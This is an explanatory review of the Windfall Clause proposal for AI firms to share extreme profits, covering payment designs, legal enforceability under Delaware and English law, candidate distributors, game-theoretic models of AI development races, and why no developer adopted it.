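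A firm could make the same promise with **contingent convertible bonds**. A bond is normally a loan that the company repays with interest. A nonprofit would hold bonds that it could exchange for shares only if the firm earned windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause* recommends non-voting shares, partly because a deal that might transfer control of a company can trigger extra legal duties for its directors.

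Existing shareholders bear the same cost whether a company pays in cash or in shares. Larks, another commenter on *FHI Report* and a former equity analyst, pointed out that a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, while one that owes $1 billion in shares can hand them over and then spend $1 billion buying other shares back.

The timing probably matters more. O'Keefe replied that, judging by feedback since the report, the best option was probably for the firm to issue the shares to a trust when it signed. These shares would rank behind all the others, so they would be worth very little at first and a lot only after a windfall. The public would own a stake from the start, instead of having to collect later from a firm that had become enormously powerful.

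Another version would **cap the dividends on each share**. Once a share had paid its holder a set total, further dividends on it would go to the clause's beneficiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to OpenAI's cap. Capping dividends addresses inequality between people more directly, because it limits what a shareholder can make from each share. But shareholders who had reached the cap would have no financial reason to care whether the company made money, though they might still have votes.

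The authors also suggest adjusting the payment to the firm's position when it signs. A firm with a better chance of a windfall would promise a smaller share of it, since the same share would have a higher expected cost. This might persuade the leading developers to sign, but it would be bad for the public, because the firms most likely to owe anything would promise the smallest shares. If a firm with a 10% chance of a windfall and a firm with a 1% chance each made a promise with the same expected cost, the first firm would promise only a tenth as much as the second.

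### Why a firm might sign

Directors would also need some reason to think the promise was good for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues offer three, all familiar from ordinary corporate philanthropy.

One potential benefit to the firm is goodwill among customers. *The Windfall Clause* cites research finding that companies that spend more on social causes tend to have better financial results. But successful companies can also afford to give more, so the correlation does not show how much the giving helps. The paper describes a "virtuous cycle" in which giving and financial success each increase the other.

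The second is recruitment. When the report came out, employees at Google and Microsoft had recently protested against military and immigration contracts, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive. The report cites a 2013 study by the economists Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that employees' enthusiasm and managers' views would probably strongly influence whether firms adopted the clause.

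The recruitment benefit would have to be large to cover the whole cost. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 researchers at $400,000 each, which was within the usual range for AI specialists at top companies in 2018. To recover $108 million a year, it would have to pay them 27% less than it otherwise would. Nyborg and Zhang's figure is higher, but it compares firms at opposite ends of the scale, whose jobs and workers may differ in other ways. A single promise about the distant future is unlikely to move a firm from one end to the other. A saving of 5%, or $20 million a year, seems more believable and would cover less than a fifth of the cost.

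The third reason, political risk, looks like the best of the three. A company that earned several per cent of world output while many people were out of work could expect governments to tax it heavily or seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm should therefore compare the clause with that future rather than one in which it keeps all its profits. Foreign governments might also leave the firm alone if their own citizens were due a share, and a country that nationalised it would anger the others expecting money.

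This argument works only if governments respond to the promise by taking less. Larks complained that the paper seemed inconsistent, since it presented the clause as protection against taxes but also said the clause was not meant to stop governments from taxing a windfall. O'Keefe answered on *FHI Report* that the clause could not legally prevent taxes but would make them less likely. If he is right, firms have a better reason to sign, but the public gains less, because it would have received some of the clause money through taxes anyway.

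O'Keefe and colleagues add that a firm would benefit from the day it signed, while any large payments would come decades later. The benefits would be worth more than payments of equal size because they would come sooner. But goodwill depends on people taking the promise seriously. Employees and voters have little reason to be grateful for a share of a windfall if it seems as remote to them as it does to shareholders.

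### Whether the promise can be both cheap and valuable

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders discount the future more steeply than the public should, which is part of their reply to the objection that a promise cannot be both cheap for firms and valuable to everyone else. In their example, the promise costs shareholders $1.08 billion at a discount rate of 10% a year. At 2% a year, a rate that someone concerned with public welfare might choose, the same payments are worth about $110 billion today, roughly 100 times as much.

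This answer does not work for money alone. If a charity can also earn 10% on its investments, it should value the promise the same as $1.08 billion in cash. It could invest the cash and have about $54 billion by 2060, enough to pay out $4.9 billion a year forever. That equals the average value of a 1% chance of $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their claim to benefits other than money, such as preventing a lasting concentration of power.

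The report elsewhere describes the clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance", which is a better answer to this objection, although the report does not use it as one. House insurance costs more than it pays out on average, but people buy it because the money arrives when they need it most. The clause would likewise pay nothing in the 99 cases out of 100 where the firm never earned a windfall, and $488 billion a year in the one case where a single company had captured a large part of the world's income and many people might have lost theirs. The money would come from shareholders who had just become extremely rich and would hardly miss it. The promise can therefore be worth more to the public than it costs the firm, even if both expect the same average payment and discount it at the same rate.

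## Whether the clause could be enforced and who would get the money

A promise to share future profits protects the public only if someone can make the firm keep it, perhaps decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues examined whether the clause could be enforced, mainly under Delaware law as it stood in 2020, because more large American companies are incorporated there than in any other state.

### Whether directors may sign

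Delaware law lets companies give to charity, and courts rarely question such gifts because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a judge will leave a decision alone if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that it would benefit the company.

Gifts must also be reasonable in size. Since a 1969 case, Delaware judges have taken guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income each year. They apply this guidance loosely. In Sullivan v. Hammer (1990), a company wanted to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court called the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which figure was right, and Delaware's supreme court agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues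 found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

Under the illustrative brackets, a windfall payment would exceed 10% of profit once the firm earned more than about 1.9% of GWP. "The Windfall Clause" therefore argues that courts should go by the expected cost at signing. It cites a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, which had promised a consultant that his wife would receive benefits after his death. The judge wrote that the relevant figure was the cost of that risk when the company took it on, whatever it later paid.

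They also compare the clause to stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options at six cents a share. Earlier that year the company was valued at $100 million. In 2012 and 2013 he used the options to buy 120 million shares for $7.2 million, and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. No board could have justified paying him that much in 2005, when it was 53 times the company's valuation, but the options were probably reasonable pay at the time.

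The comparison with Zuckerberg's stock options is good evidence that judges should ignore hindsight, but weaker evidence that they would accept a windfall promise as a reasonable gift. Facebook got Zuckerberg's work in return, and the options gave him a reason to do it well. A company that signed the clause would get goodwill, and would give up the most when its profits were highest. Facebook also paid in new shares rather than cash, so the options most resemble the version of the clause in which the firm pays in shares.

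The tax guideline suits some firms better than others. Apple earned about $60 billion in 2018, so it could have given away roughly $6 billion within the 10% limit, far more than the $1.08 billion that signing would cost in the $5 trillion example. A startup that loses money has no taxable income, so its limit would be zero, and its directors would have to persuade a judge that the guideline should not apply to them.

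Chinese directors may find it easier to justify signing the clause. China's company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce that provision. *The Windfall Clause* stresses that its authors are not experts on Chinese law.

### Whether the promise would bind

The safest way to make the promise binding is an ordinary contract, in which each side gives something. In return, the distributor could promise to publicise the firm's generosity or to set up charitable programmes. American courts accept contracts in which one side gives far less than the other. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* (2022), the first in a series of EA Forum posts on the clause in other countries, John Bridge writes that even a $1 payment would be enough.

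Courts usually refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, but many American states make an exception for charitable pledges. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, such pledges are binding even if the charity cannot prove that it relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor pledges $100,000 to a university in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. Courts in California and New York still ask whether anyone acted on the pledge, and a distributor could meet that test by setting itself up to receive the money. English law is stricter because, as Bridge points out, nobody there can sue just because they relied on a promise. The distributor would have to give something in return, or the firm would have to make its promise in a deed, a formal document that binds without any exchange.

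Even if the promise is binding, it is still not obvious how directors could lawfully pay when the windfall came, if giving away a fifth of the profits would normally breach their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that this looks contradictory, since directors might be free to sign the promise but not to keep it. They expect a court to find the payment lawful if the promise was a reasonable bet when the directors made it. That seems right to me, because by then the payment is a debt and no longer a gift. Similarly, an insurer's directors do not breach their duties when the company pays claims after a hurricane, even though it loses money on those policies.

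A shareholder who wanted to stop the payment would also face a time limit. Delaware courts normally allow three years from the day of the wrong to challenge a breach of directors' duties. In Kahn v. Seaboard (1993), shareholders had sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that the wrong continued for as long as the company performed the contract. The judge rejected this argument because, while the contract stood, its payments were "legal obligations, not wrongs".

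Courts also hesitate to take contractual rights away from an innocent outsider. In a 2012 case about the takeover of El Paso, an energy company, the judge thought the shareholders would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm, but he refused to rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense. In the 1980s fight over Revlon, however, a court did block a friendly bidder's contractual rights, partly because that bidder had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor might not look innocent either if it persuaded directors to sign when both sides knew a windfall was close.

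### How a firm might avoid paying

A firm could try to book its profits in a company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the parent company sign and that the profits of all its subsidiaries count, wherever they are earned. American companies used to postpone tax by keeping profits abroad, but a contract need not allow the same delay. A firm that moved profits anyway might break the law against transfers meant to cheat creditors, or the duty to perform a contract in good faith. These answers are convincing if the parent signs, but a subsidiary that signs alone has little control over what its parent earns.

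A firm could also pay everything out to shareholders before the distributor collected. Dividends do not reduce profit, so the debt would stay the same, but there might be no money left to pay it. Delaware generally allows dividends only out of a company's surplus, which is what remains after subtracting its stated capital and its debts, including the debt under the clause. A narrow exception covers companies that have no surplus but have made a recent profit. *The Windfall Clause* suggests requiring the firm to pay the distributor before it uses this exception.

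In the comments on Bridge's post, a reader named Will raised a variation in which the firm buys assets from its own shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge doubted that shareholders would own anything valuable enough to hide a windfall, and thought a court would easily recognise the bad faith.

Selling the AI itself is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues respond with an example in which a firm's AI assets are worth $X trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that. If shareholders could keep the whole sale price, they would gain from any price above a third of $X trillion. But the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of it too. Shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid at least the full $X trillion, and then the distributor would get at least as much as it would have without the sale.

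This reply assumes that the clause takes the same fraction of the sale price as of the later profits, but under the proposed brackets the fractions differ. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of soon earning $5 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income would be worth $50 trillion, so a 2% chance of it is worth $1 trillion. If the firm keeps the AI, the clause takes just under 10% of any windfall, which leaves shareholders with a prospect worth about $902 billion. If the firm sells the AI for $1 trillion when GWP is $100 trillion, it owes only $9 billion, and shareholders keep $991 billion. Selling leaves them better off at any price above about $910 billion, and the buyer owes nothing if the windfall arrives.

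The brackets have the opposite effect once the windfall is certain, because a huge sale price received in a single year would fall mostly in the highest bracket. The main risk is therefore an early sale. A clause based on market value might reduce that risk, since the firm would begin to owe money as its prospects improved. Requiring any buyer to sign the clause might also reduce it, but would make the AI harder to sell.

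### What a court could order

Bridge, then a law student, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022) that even if the distributor proved that the firm had broken its promise, English courts often could not provide a useful remedy.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept to the contract. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could have expected as "not unlikely" when they signed. If a loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chances but ignores any that amount to "remote speculation". A distributor that sued over an early sale would need the firm's confidential records to convince a judge that unfinished software might soon earn more than 1% of world output, and a sceptical judge might award almost nothing.

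A court can also order the firm to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. It will normally refuse if damages would be adequate, and it may find them adequate when the promise was to pay money. It will also refuse if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with someone who had acted in good faith. An honest buyer of the AI could therefore keep it. The distributor could ask for an order to prevent the sale, but a firm can transfer intellectual property instantly, before outsiders know.

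Bridge concludes that a firm close to a windfall would usually do better to break the contract, because it would then pay only if it lost in court. Even with a 90% chance of losing and having to pay in full, the firm in the $5 trillion example would save on average about $49 billion of the $488 billion it owes each year, before legal costs.

By the same reasoning, almost any debtor should refuse to pay. Most debtors pay because courts reliably enforce plain debts and because defaulting damages their reputation. Bridge acknowledges leaving out reputation, political risk and the consciences of the people in charge. He also expects no difficulty enforcing payments that are already due, since a judge would be unlikely to call a windfall speculative once the firm had earned it. His argument is strongest for a breach before the windfall, such as an early sale.

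An exchange under his introductory post reached the same conclusion. Will asked whether a court would value the broken promise as of the day of signing, when a windfall looked remote. Bridge replied that English law covers losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract, and that a huge payment was the whole point of this one, though he expected a judge to discount the total. Will accepted this for a firm that openly refused to pay, then described a less obvious breach.

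In Will's example, a shareholder privately believes that one division of the firm has a 30% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the division to a company that has not signed the clause, in exchange for that company's shares. The firm then gives those shares to its own shareholders. They still own the division's future profits, but the clause no longer applies to those profits. The distributor would have to prove what the division was worth when it was sold. Bridge added that the distributor would also have to prove that the buyer had acted in bad faith to get the sale undone.

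He suggested several repairs:

- The contract could send disputes about the likelihood of a windfall to a panel of experts. But experts disagree widely about AI, and the firm would push for sceptics.
- Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. Bridge thought an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty, because it could lead to enormous damages.
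- The distributor could give something in return, so that the promise was not purely a gift.
- The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy. Courts probably would not feel bound by this, but it might discourage a breach.
- The firm could promise a special class of shares. Courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something that the other side cannot buy elsewhere.

Bridge also wanted an experienced barrister to check his analysis, which covered only English law. He shelved the project in 2023.

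The proposed declaration also conflicts with the argument that directors may sign the clause. In Delaware, they would argue that a windfall was improbable and the expected cost small. A signed statement that a windfall was a realistic prospect would help the distributor collect damages, but it would also help a shareholder argue that the directors had given away too much.

Giving the distributor shares seems to be the best solution, particularly if the firm issues them when it signs, because the distributor would not have to prove what it had lost. If it held ordinary shares, it would also get its portion of the new company's shares in Will's example. It might not get them under the version O'Keefe later favoured, in which the distributor's shares rank behind all the others until there is a windfall. The contract would have to specify what happens to the distributor's shares when the firm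 sells or spins off a division.

### Whether anyone could sue so powerful a firm

All these remedies assume that the firm would obey a court. A firm that owed a large sum under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues say it might use its resources to win any lawsuit, find loopholes that nobody had anticipated, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. A very capable AI system could help it do all of these.

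*The Windfall Clause* proposes choosing courts that are stable and have wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Most of these safeguards are promises by the same firm. If the firm could ignore a judgment for $488 billion, it could also refuse to pay the lawyers or share its AI. A stake that the distributor already holds is more robust, but its value still depends on courts protecting shareholders' rights.

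The clause would not weaken the firm much either. In the $5 trillion example, the firm keeps more than $4.5 trillion a year, more than enough to outspend any opponent. The paper acknowledges that the rule of law depends on factors far beyond the project.

The same objection applies to taxes, since a firm that could defy a court might also defy a tax office. But governments have police, can seize assets and can change the law if the firm finds a loophole. A private distributor lacks these powers and would need a government's help to collect. The clause is therefore most useful when the state is still strong enough to enforce contracts but has not passed or collected a suitable tax. That is quite plausible, particularly for sharing money across borders, because voters in the firm's home country have little reason to tax it for the benefit of foreigners.

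### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues set four criteria for the distributor. It should do as much good as possible with each dollar (effectiveness), and it should have safeguards against corruption and favouritism (accountability). The people it is meant to help should have a say (legitimacy). Firms should find it attractive enough to sign (buy-in). The authors offered three rough designs, which a final plan could combine or replace:

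| | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | Trustees, under the terms of the trust | An oversight body that could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives |
| Who receives | The projects that most improve human welfare per dollar | Every living person, or every adult, in equal shares | Teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals |
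| What the firm gains | Publicity from successful projects | Goodwill from everyone, and possibly a buyout | A role in the work and a showcase for AI |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would probably do the most good per dollar. Its managers could earn bonuses based on the years of healthy life their grants added. The report cites GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found that preventing malaria and treating children for worms did more good per dollar than handing out cash. That counts against the Windfall Trust, which would hand out cash, about $49 a person each year in the $5 trillion example.

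But the best projects are mostly in the poorest countries, so the expert fund might do little for an office worker in Ohio who lost her job to AI. The authors recognise that a distributor might aim to repair the harm done by AI instead of doing the most good overall. One team in the AI for Good Fund could do that by paying people who had lost their jobs to study or help in their communities. The fund's focus on AI would be a handicap where simpler aid, such as mosquito nets, would help more than software.

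The expert fund would have the most detailed safeguards against misuse. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly helped their own country. A limit on what any one country could receive would reduce the damage if someone corrupted a manager. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, so *The Windfall Clause* adopts the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter give an outside party the right to monitor and sue them.

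Beneficiaries of the Windfall Trust could sue the trustees, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $49 a year, so an outside monitor would be useful there too. The AI for Good Fund has a more obvious conflict of interest, because AI firms could sit on its oversight body and the signatory could pay part of its debt with its own AI services. Under the proposal, it could do this only when a team had asked for the services, but someone would still have to value them.

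**Legitimacy.** The Windfall Trust is easy to defend because it treats everyone equally, but it doesn't give people a vote on how the trustees manage the money. The AI for Good Fund would pursue goals that governments have already agreed on. The expert fund is the least legitimate, since nobody elects its managers and many people would get nothing from it. The authors suggest setting aside a fixed sum for each country, perhaps in proportion to its population, which would gain political support but make the fund somewhat less effective.

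All three designs offer the firm good publicity as a reason to sign. The Windfall Trust could also use its money to buy the firm or some of its assets, so that investors recovered part of what they had given up. That might make signing more attractive, but the trust would have less cash to hand out and could end up running an AI company.

The firm's willingness to pay would also depend on who distributed the money. If billions of people expected a yearly payment, a default would anger them and put governments under pressure to help collect. Few voters would notice if an expert fund lost its income. The Windfall Trust might therefore be the most likely of the three to receive its money, even if it did less good with each dollar.

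## How the clause would affect competition between developers

If every developer signed the Windfall Clause, each might have less reason to cut corners on safety, because falling behind would matter less if the winner had to share its profits. But investors may prefer firms that keep all their profits, so if only some developers signed, those least willing to share may take the lead.

### The race without a clause

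*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) develops the hopeful prediction mathematically. It extends a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several firms race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. If the winner has been careless, its system may cause a disaster that destroys the value of the prize for everyone.

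Each firm starts with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system would avoid disaster. Safety takes time, so the firm's score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins.

Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to every firm. The model also needs a number for how much a firm minds a rival winning, which Armstrong and his co-authors called enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a firm is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds that victory as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the average payoffs are

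winner: *s*

each loser: (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next firm by a gap *G*. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *G*. It then gets almost *s* − *G* instead of (1 − *e*) × *s*, so it gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *G* ÷ *e*. The leader therefore cannot be any safer than *G* ÷ *e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

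If two firms have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the gap is 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing.

### What the clause changes

Bova and colleagues describe a windfall clause with two numbers. The pledged share, *q*, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. "Donation enmity", *d*, measures how far the chosen causes differ from the firm's own values. At *d* = 0 the firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at *d* = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. The payoffs become

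winner: (1 − *q* × *d*) × *s*

each loser: [(1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*) + *q* × (1 − *d*)] × *s*

The loser now likes part of what happens when a rival wins, so it has less to gain by overtaking. The race goes exactly as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q* × *d*)

For the two firms above, suppose that *d* is 0.25, so that each values a donated dollar at 75 cents:

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
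|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 43% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Two-thirds | 0.20 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both firms do better with a large pledge than with none, even though it leaves them a smaller share of the prize, because without a pledge the prize probably won't survive. The leader does best with a pledge of two-thirds, the smallest that makes it completely safe.

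The race barely changes in the 10% row, which is roughly the Windfall Function's average rate on a $5 trillion profit. Even at 18%, the average rate for a firm that earns a tenth of world output, the leader's safety would rise only to 47%. O'Keefe and his co-authors designed their brackets to share wealth, and a clause meant to slow a race would have to take much more of the profits.

### When firms gain from joining

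If firms sign before they know their capabilities, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees complete safety, because two firms might turn out to be almost level. The paper's main example has two firms, capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, and enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the average chance of disaster is about 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge, there is no disaster and each firm gets 1 − *d*. Both firms therefore gain if *d* is below about 0.42, meaning that they value donated money at least 58% as much as their own.

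Bova and colleagues found that firms accept less attractive causes as the race gets more dangerous. Adding a third firm raises the chance of disaster to about 32% and the limit on *d* to 0.54. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than gave it to the chosen causes. The limit also rises when enmity is higher, or when firms' capabilities are closer together relative to the cost of safety.

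In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that a race becomes more dangerous when more firms divide the same resources, because the firms shift spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off for it on average. Firms in that position should welcome a way to bind themselves, and the researchers found that commitment devices can sometimes improve welfare.

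Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without agreeing to share profits. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either both race or both hold back, and when it is high, only holding back is stable. If that is right, firms would be most willing to sign a clause when the race is most dangerous, which is also when they would need it least.

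### Whether firms would want to withdraw

Bova and colleagues also considered a late clause, which firms negotiate once they know each other's capabilities. They found that firms would often accept a late clause more readily than an early one, and concluded that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave.

This conclusion looks too strong, even within the paper's model. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without a clause, so a pledge only costs it money. In the main example, the leader is that far ahead in 56% of races. If the firms had signed an early pledge of the whole prize, with *d* at 0.25, the leader would get 0.75. In about 66% of races, that is less than it would get with no clause. The paper reaches a more favourable result partly because it counts leaders that are already safe as willing to join, even though the only clause that suits them pledges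 nothing.

The leader in a close race wants to keep the clause, and close races are the dangerous ones. If the clause were meant only to improve safety, it could work even if firms kept it only in close races. But the public would also want a share of the profits from a firm that won easily, and that firm would have a strong incentive to withdraw.

It is also unclear whether firms should know each other's positions. In the 2016 model this knowledge often makes the race more dangerous, because a follower that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model firms can respond to what they see, so hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Firms in the 2016 model choose their safety level only once, which explains most of the difference.

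Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a simpler race on 338 people. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Each unsafe move increased the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and when they were behind.

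The experiment's results fit the idea that close rivals provoke each other, but they also suggest that people in a race respond less to the stakes than the models assume. That would be a problem for a clause that works by changing the stakes. The researchers kept the prize rules the same and made the risk private, so they did not test profit-sharing directly.

### Firms that care only about profit

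The results of the 2021 model depend on firms valuing the donations. If a firm cares only about its own profit, *d* is 1, and effective enmity stays at *e* however much the firms pledge. The clause reduces the payoffs from winning safely and from winning recklessly by the same proportion, so the firm makes the same choice as before.

A smaller prize can still make selfish firms more cautious if they have something else to lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, each with a business that it keeps whether or not it wins, as long as there is no catastrophe. When the winner's prize makes up half of the labs' combined value, the labs put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, they put in about 8%, and the chance falls to 49%.

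Lowering the chance of catastrophe from a half to a quarter would require cutting the prize by two-thirds. Gan's equations imply that a 10% cut in the prize would leave the chance between 66% and 75%. The cut must also fall mainly on the winner, since taking the same fraction from every lab would leave the incentive to win unchanged. The clause's rising brackets help because they take a larger share of larger profits. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that competition for the prize explains less of the danger if the starting risk is 25%.

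Bova and colleagues also assume that there is a single winner, that a disaster would hurt all firms equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. If a firm could earn a windfall safely through a series of popular products, the clause would cost it money without preventing a disaster.

Most importantly, each firm has to believe that the winner will pay. In the two-firm example, a pledge of two-thirds makes the leader completely safe. If both firms think payment is only 50% likely, that pledge works like a pledge of one-third, and the leader's safety drops to 55%. The paper argues that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, since they gain so much from a clause that works. They would still need to find an enforceable contract.

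### If only some firms sign

The 2021 paper proposes that the clause take effect only after every competitor has joined, so that no firm would be bound while a rival was free. But a single refusal would keep the clause from taking effect, and a new competitor could enter later.

A developer can benefit from signing alone. If only the leader in the two-firm example pledges half the prize, losing hurts the follower less, so the leader can raise its safety from 40% to 53% and still win. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.47. This assumes that signing does not slow the leader down. If its capability fell by about 4%, from 1.2 to 1.15, its safety would return to 40% and it would be worse off than if it had never signed.

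A developer that signed the clause could fall behind if signing made it harder to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, because investors can expect higher returns from a firm that owes nothing under the clause, so the firms most willing to share might lose the race. Suppose a startup would be worth $11 billion after raising $1 billion. The new investors need a stake worth $1 billion, or 9.1% of the company. If the clause takes a tenth of the company's value, they need 10.1%. If it takes half, they need 18.2%. The disadvantage is modest under the proposed brackets but serious under a clause strong enough to make the race much safer.

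To reassure investors, the 2020 report proposes paying the distributor in shares and letting the firm issue new shares to investors whose claim to the windfall would rank ahead of the distributor's. In the comments on *FHI Report*, Larks doubted that this would help, because investors in a signatory worry about their share of a great success. Ranking first mainly protects investors when a company fails, and a failed company would owe nothing under the clause anyway.

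The firm could instead exempt new shares from the clause. Larks agreed this would attract investors, but pointed out that it would also let the firm escape its obligation. If a firm with 80 shares signed and later issued 720 exempt ones, the clause would cover only a tenth of the company, and its top rate would fall from 50% of extra profit to 5%. The firm could then buy back the original shares and owe nothing.

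So the reply does not remove the cost. If new investors don't bear it, the founders and other early shareholders must, or the public must accept less. Founders who care about the cause might agree to bear it, but they would still give up more of their company than a rival's founders would to raise the same money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives turn out to be unavoidable.

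A signatory might also invest less after the windfall arrived. Larks gave the example of a project that earns 20% before tax. With corporate tax at about 25% and the clause at 50%, its top rate, the return would be only 5%, too low for a risky project. In the 20% bracket, the return would be 11%. The report counters that such a firm would still have plenty to invest, and that slower innovation may be acceptable when its risks fall on others.

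High taxes could make the clause's burden impossible to meet, because the clause applies to profit before tax and the firm could deduct only part of its payment. If a government taxed windfall profits at 60%, the tax and the clause's top rate could together take more than 100% of each extra dollar of profit. The firm could avoid this by basing the clause on profit after tax. O'Keefe and his co-authors tentatively suggest letting a suitable tax replace the clause payment.

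### Whether chief executives would race harder

All these arguments treat a firm as a single decision-maker, but a chief executive's goals may differ from the shareholders'. In the EA Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argued that the clause could make winning the AI race more attractive to the chief executive.

Without a clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company can spend about 10% of its profits as he or she likes. If the clause takes half the profits, the founder's own share falls to 5%, but he or she may also decide which causes receive that half. A founder with strong political or charitable ambitions might much prefer this arrangement.

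The clause would also make losing the race worse. An executive who loses to an ordinary company may still share in its profits by owning some of its stock through a pension or an index fund. Under the clause, part of those profits would go to a rival's favourite causes, and many technology executives strongly dislike each other's politics.

The 2021 model can represent this objection if the winner and the loser value the donations differently. Suppose the two firms pledge half the prize, and each executive values control of the donations as much as their own money. The clause then has no effect on safety if each minds a rival's donations as much as a rival's profits. If each considers a rival's donations three-quarters as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety falls from 40% to 32%.

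Readers of the post replied that the 2020 report would send the money to a body outside the firm's control. Larks answered that no company had yet set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would strongly influence the design of one. Another reader asked whether board oversight would help. Larks thought it would prevent gross abuses, such as buying yachts, but would leave the executive free to choose between charities. Many technology companies have weak boards, often because the founders hold shares with extra votes.

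One reader suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve executives' incentives, but shareholders who already gave to charity could give less of their own money, and the clause would then achieve very little.

Larks proposed that all firms name the same recipients in advance. The post lists several candidates, including the American government, the United Nations and a special class of non-voting shareholders, and finds fault with most of them. Equal cash payments to everyone might be hard to deliver, but they seem the best fit for this problem because the winning executive would have no money to direct and the losing one would receive the same payment as everyone else.

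## Why no AI developer signed

No AI developer is known to have joined the Windfall Clause, even though the promise costs little. Bova and colleagues, who modelled the clause's effect on an AI race, wrote in 2021 that firms would need a reason to join and would have to believe the commitments were credible. No developer is known to have explained why it didn't join, so most explanations are based on what firms did.

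### The evidence that nobody signed

The best evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause by 2025?* (AABoyles, 2020), posted in May 2020, asked users how likely adoption was. The forecast from the 121 people who answered ended at 1%, and the site resolved the question as "No" in February 2025.

That result covers only major companies up to 1 January 2025. No signatory is known among small developers or from the nearly two years since, but the evidence there is weaker because nobody seems to have looked systematically.

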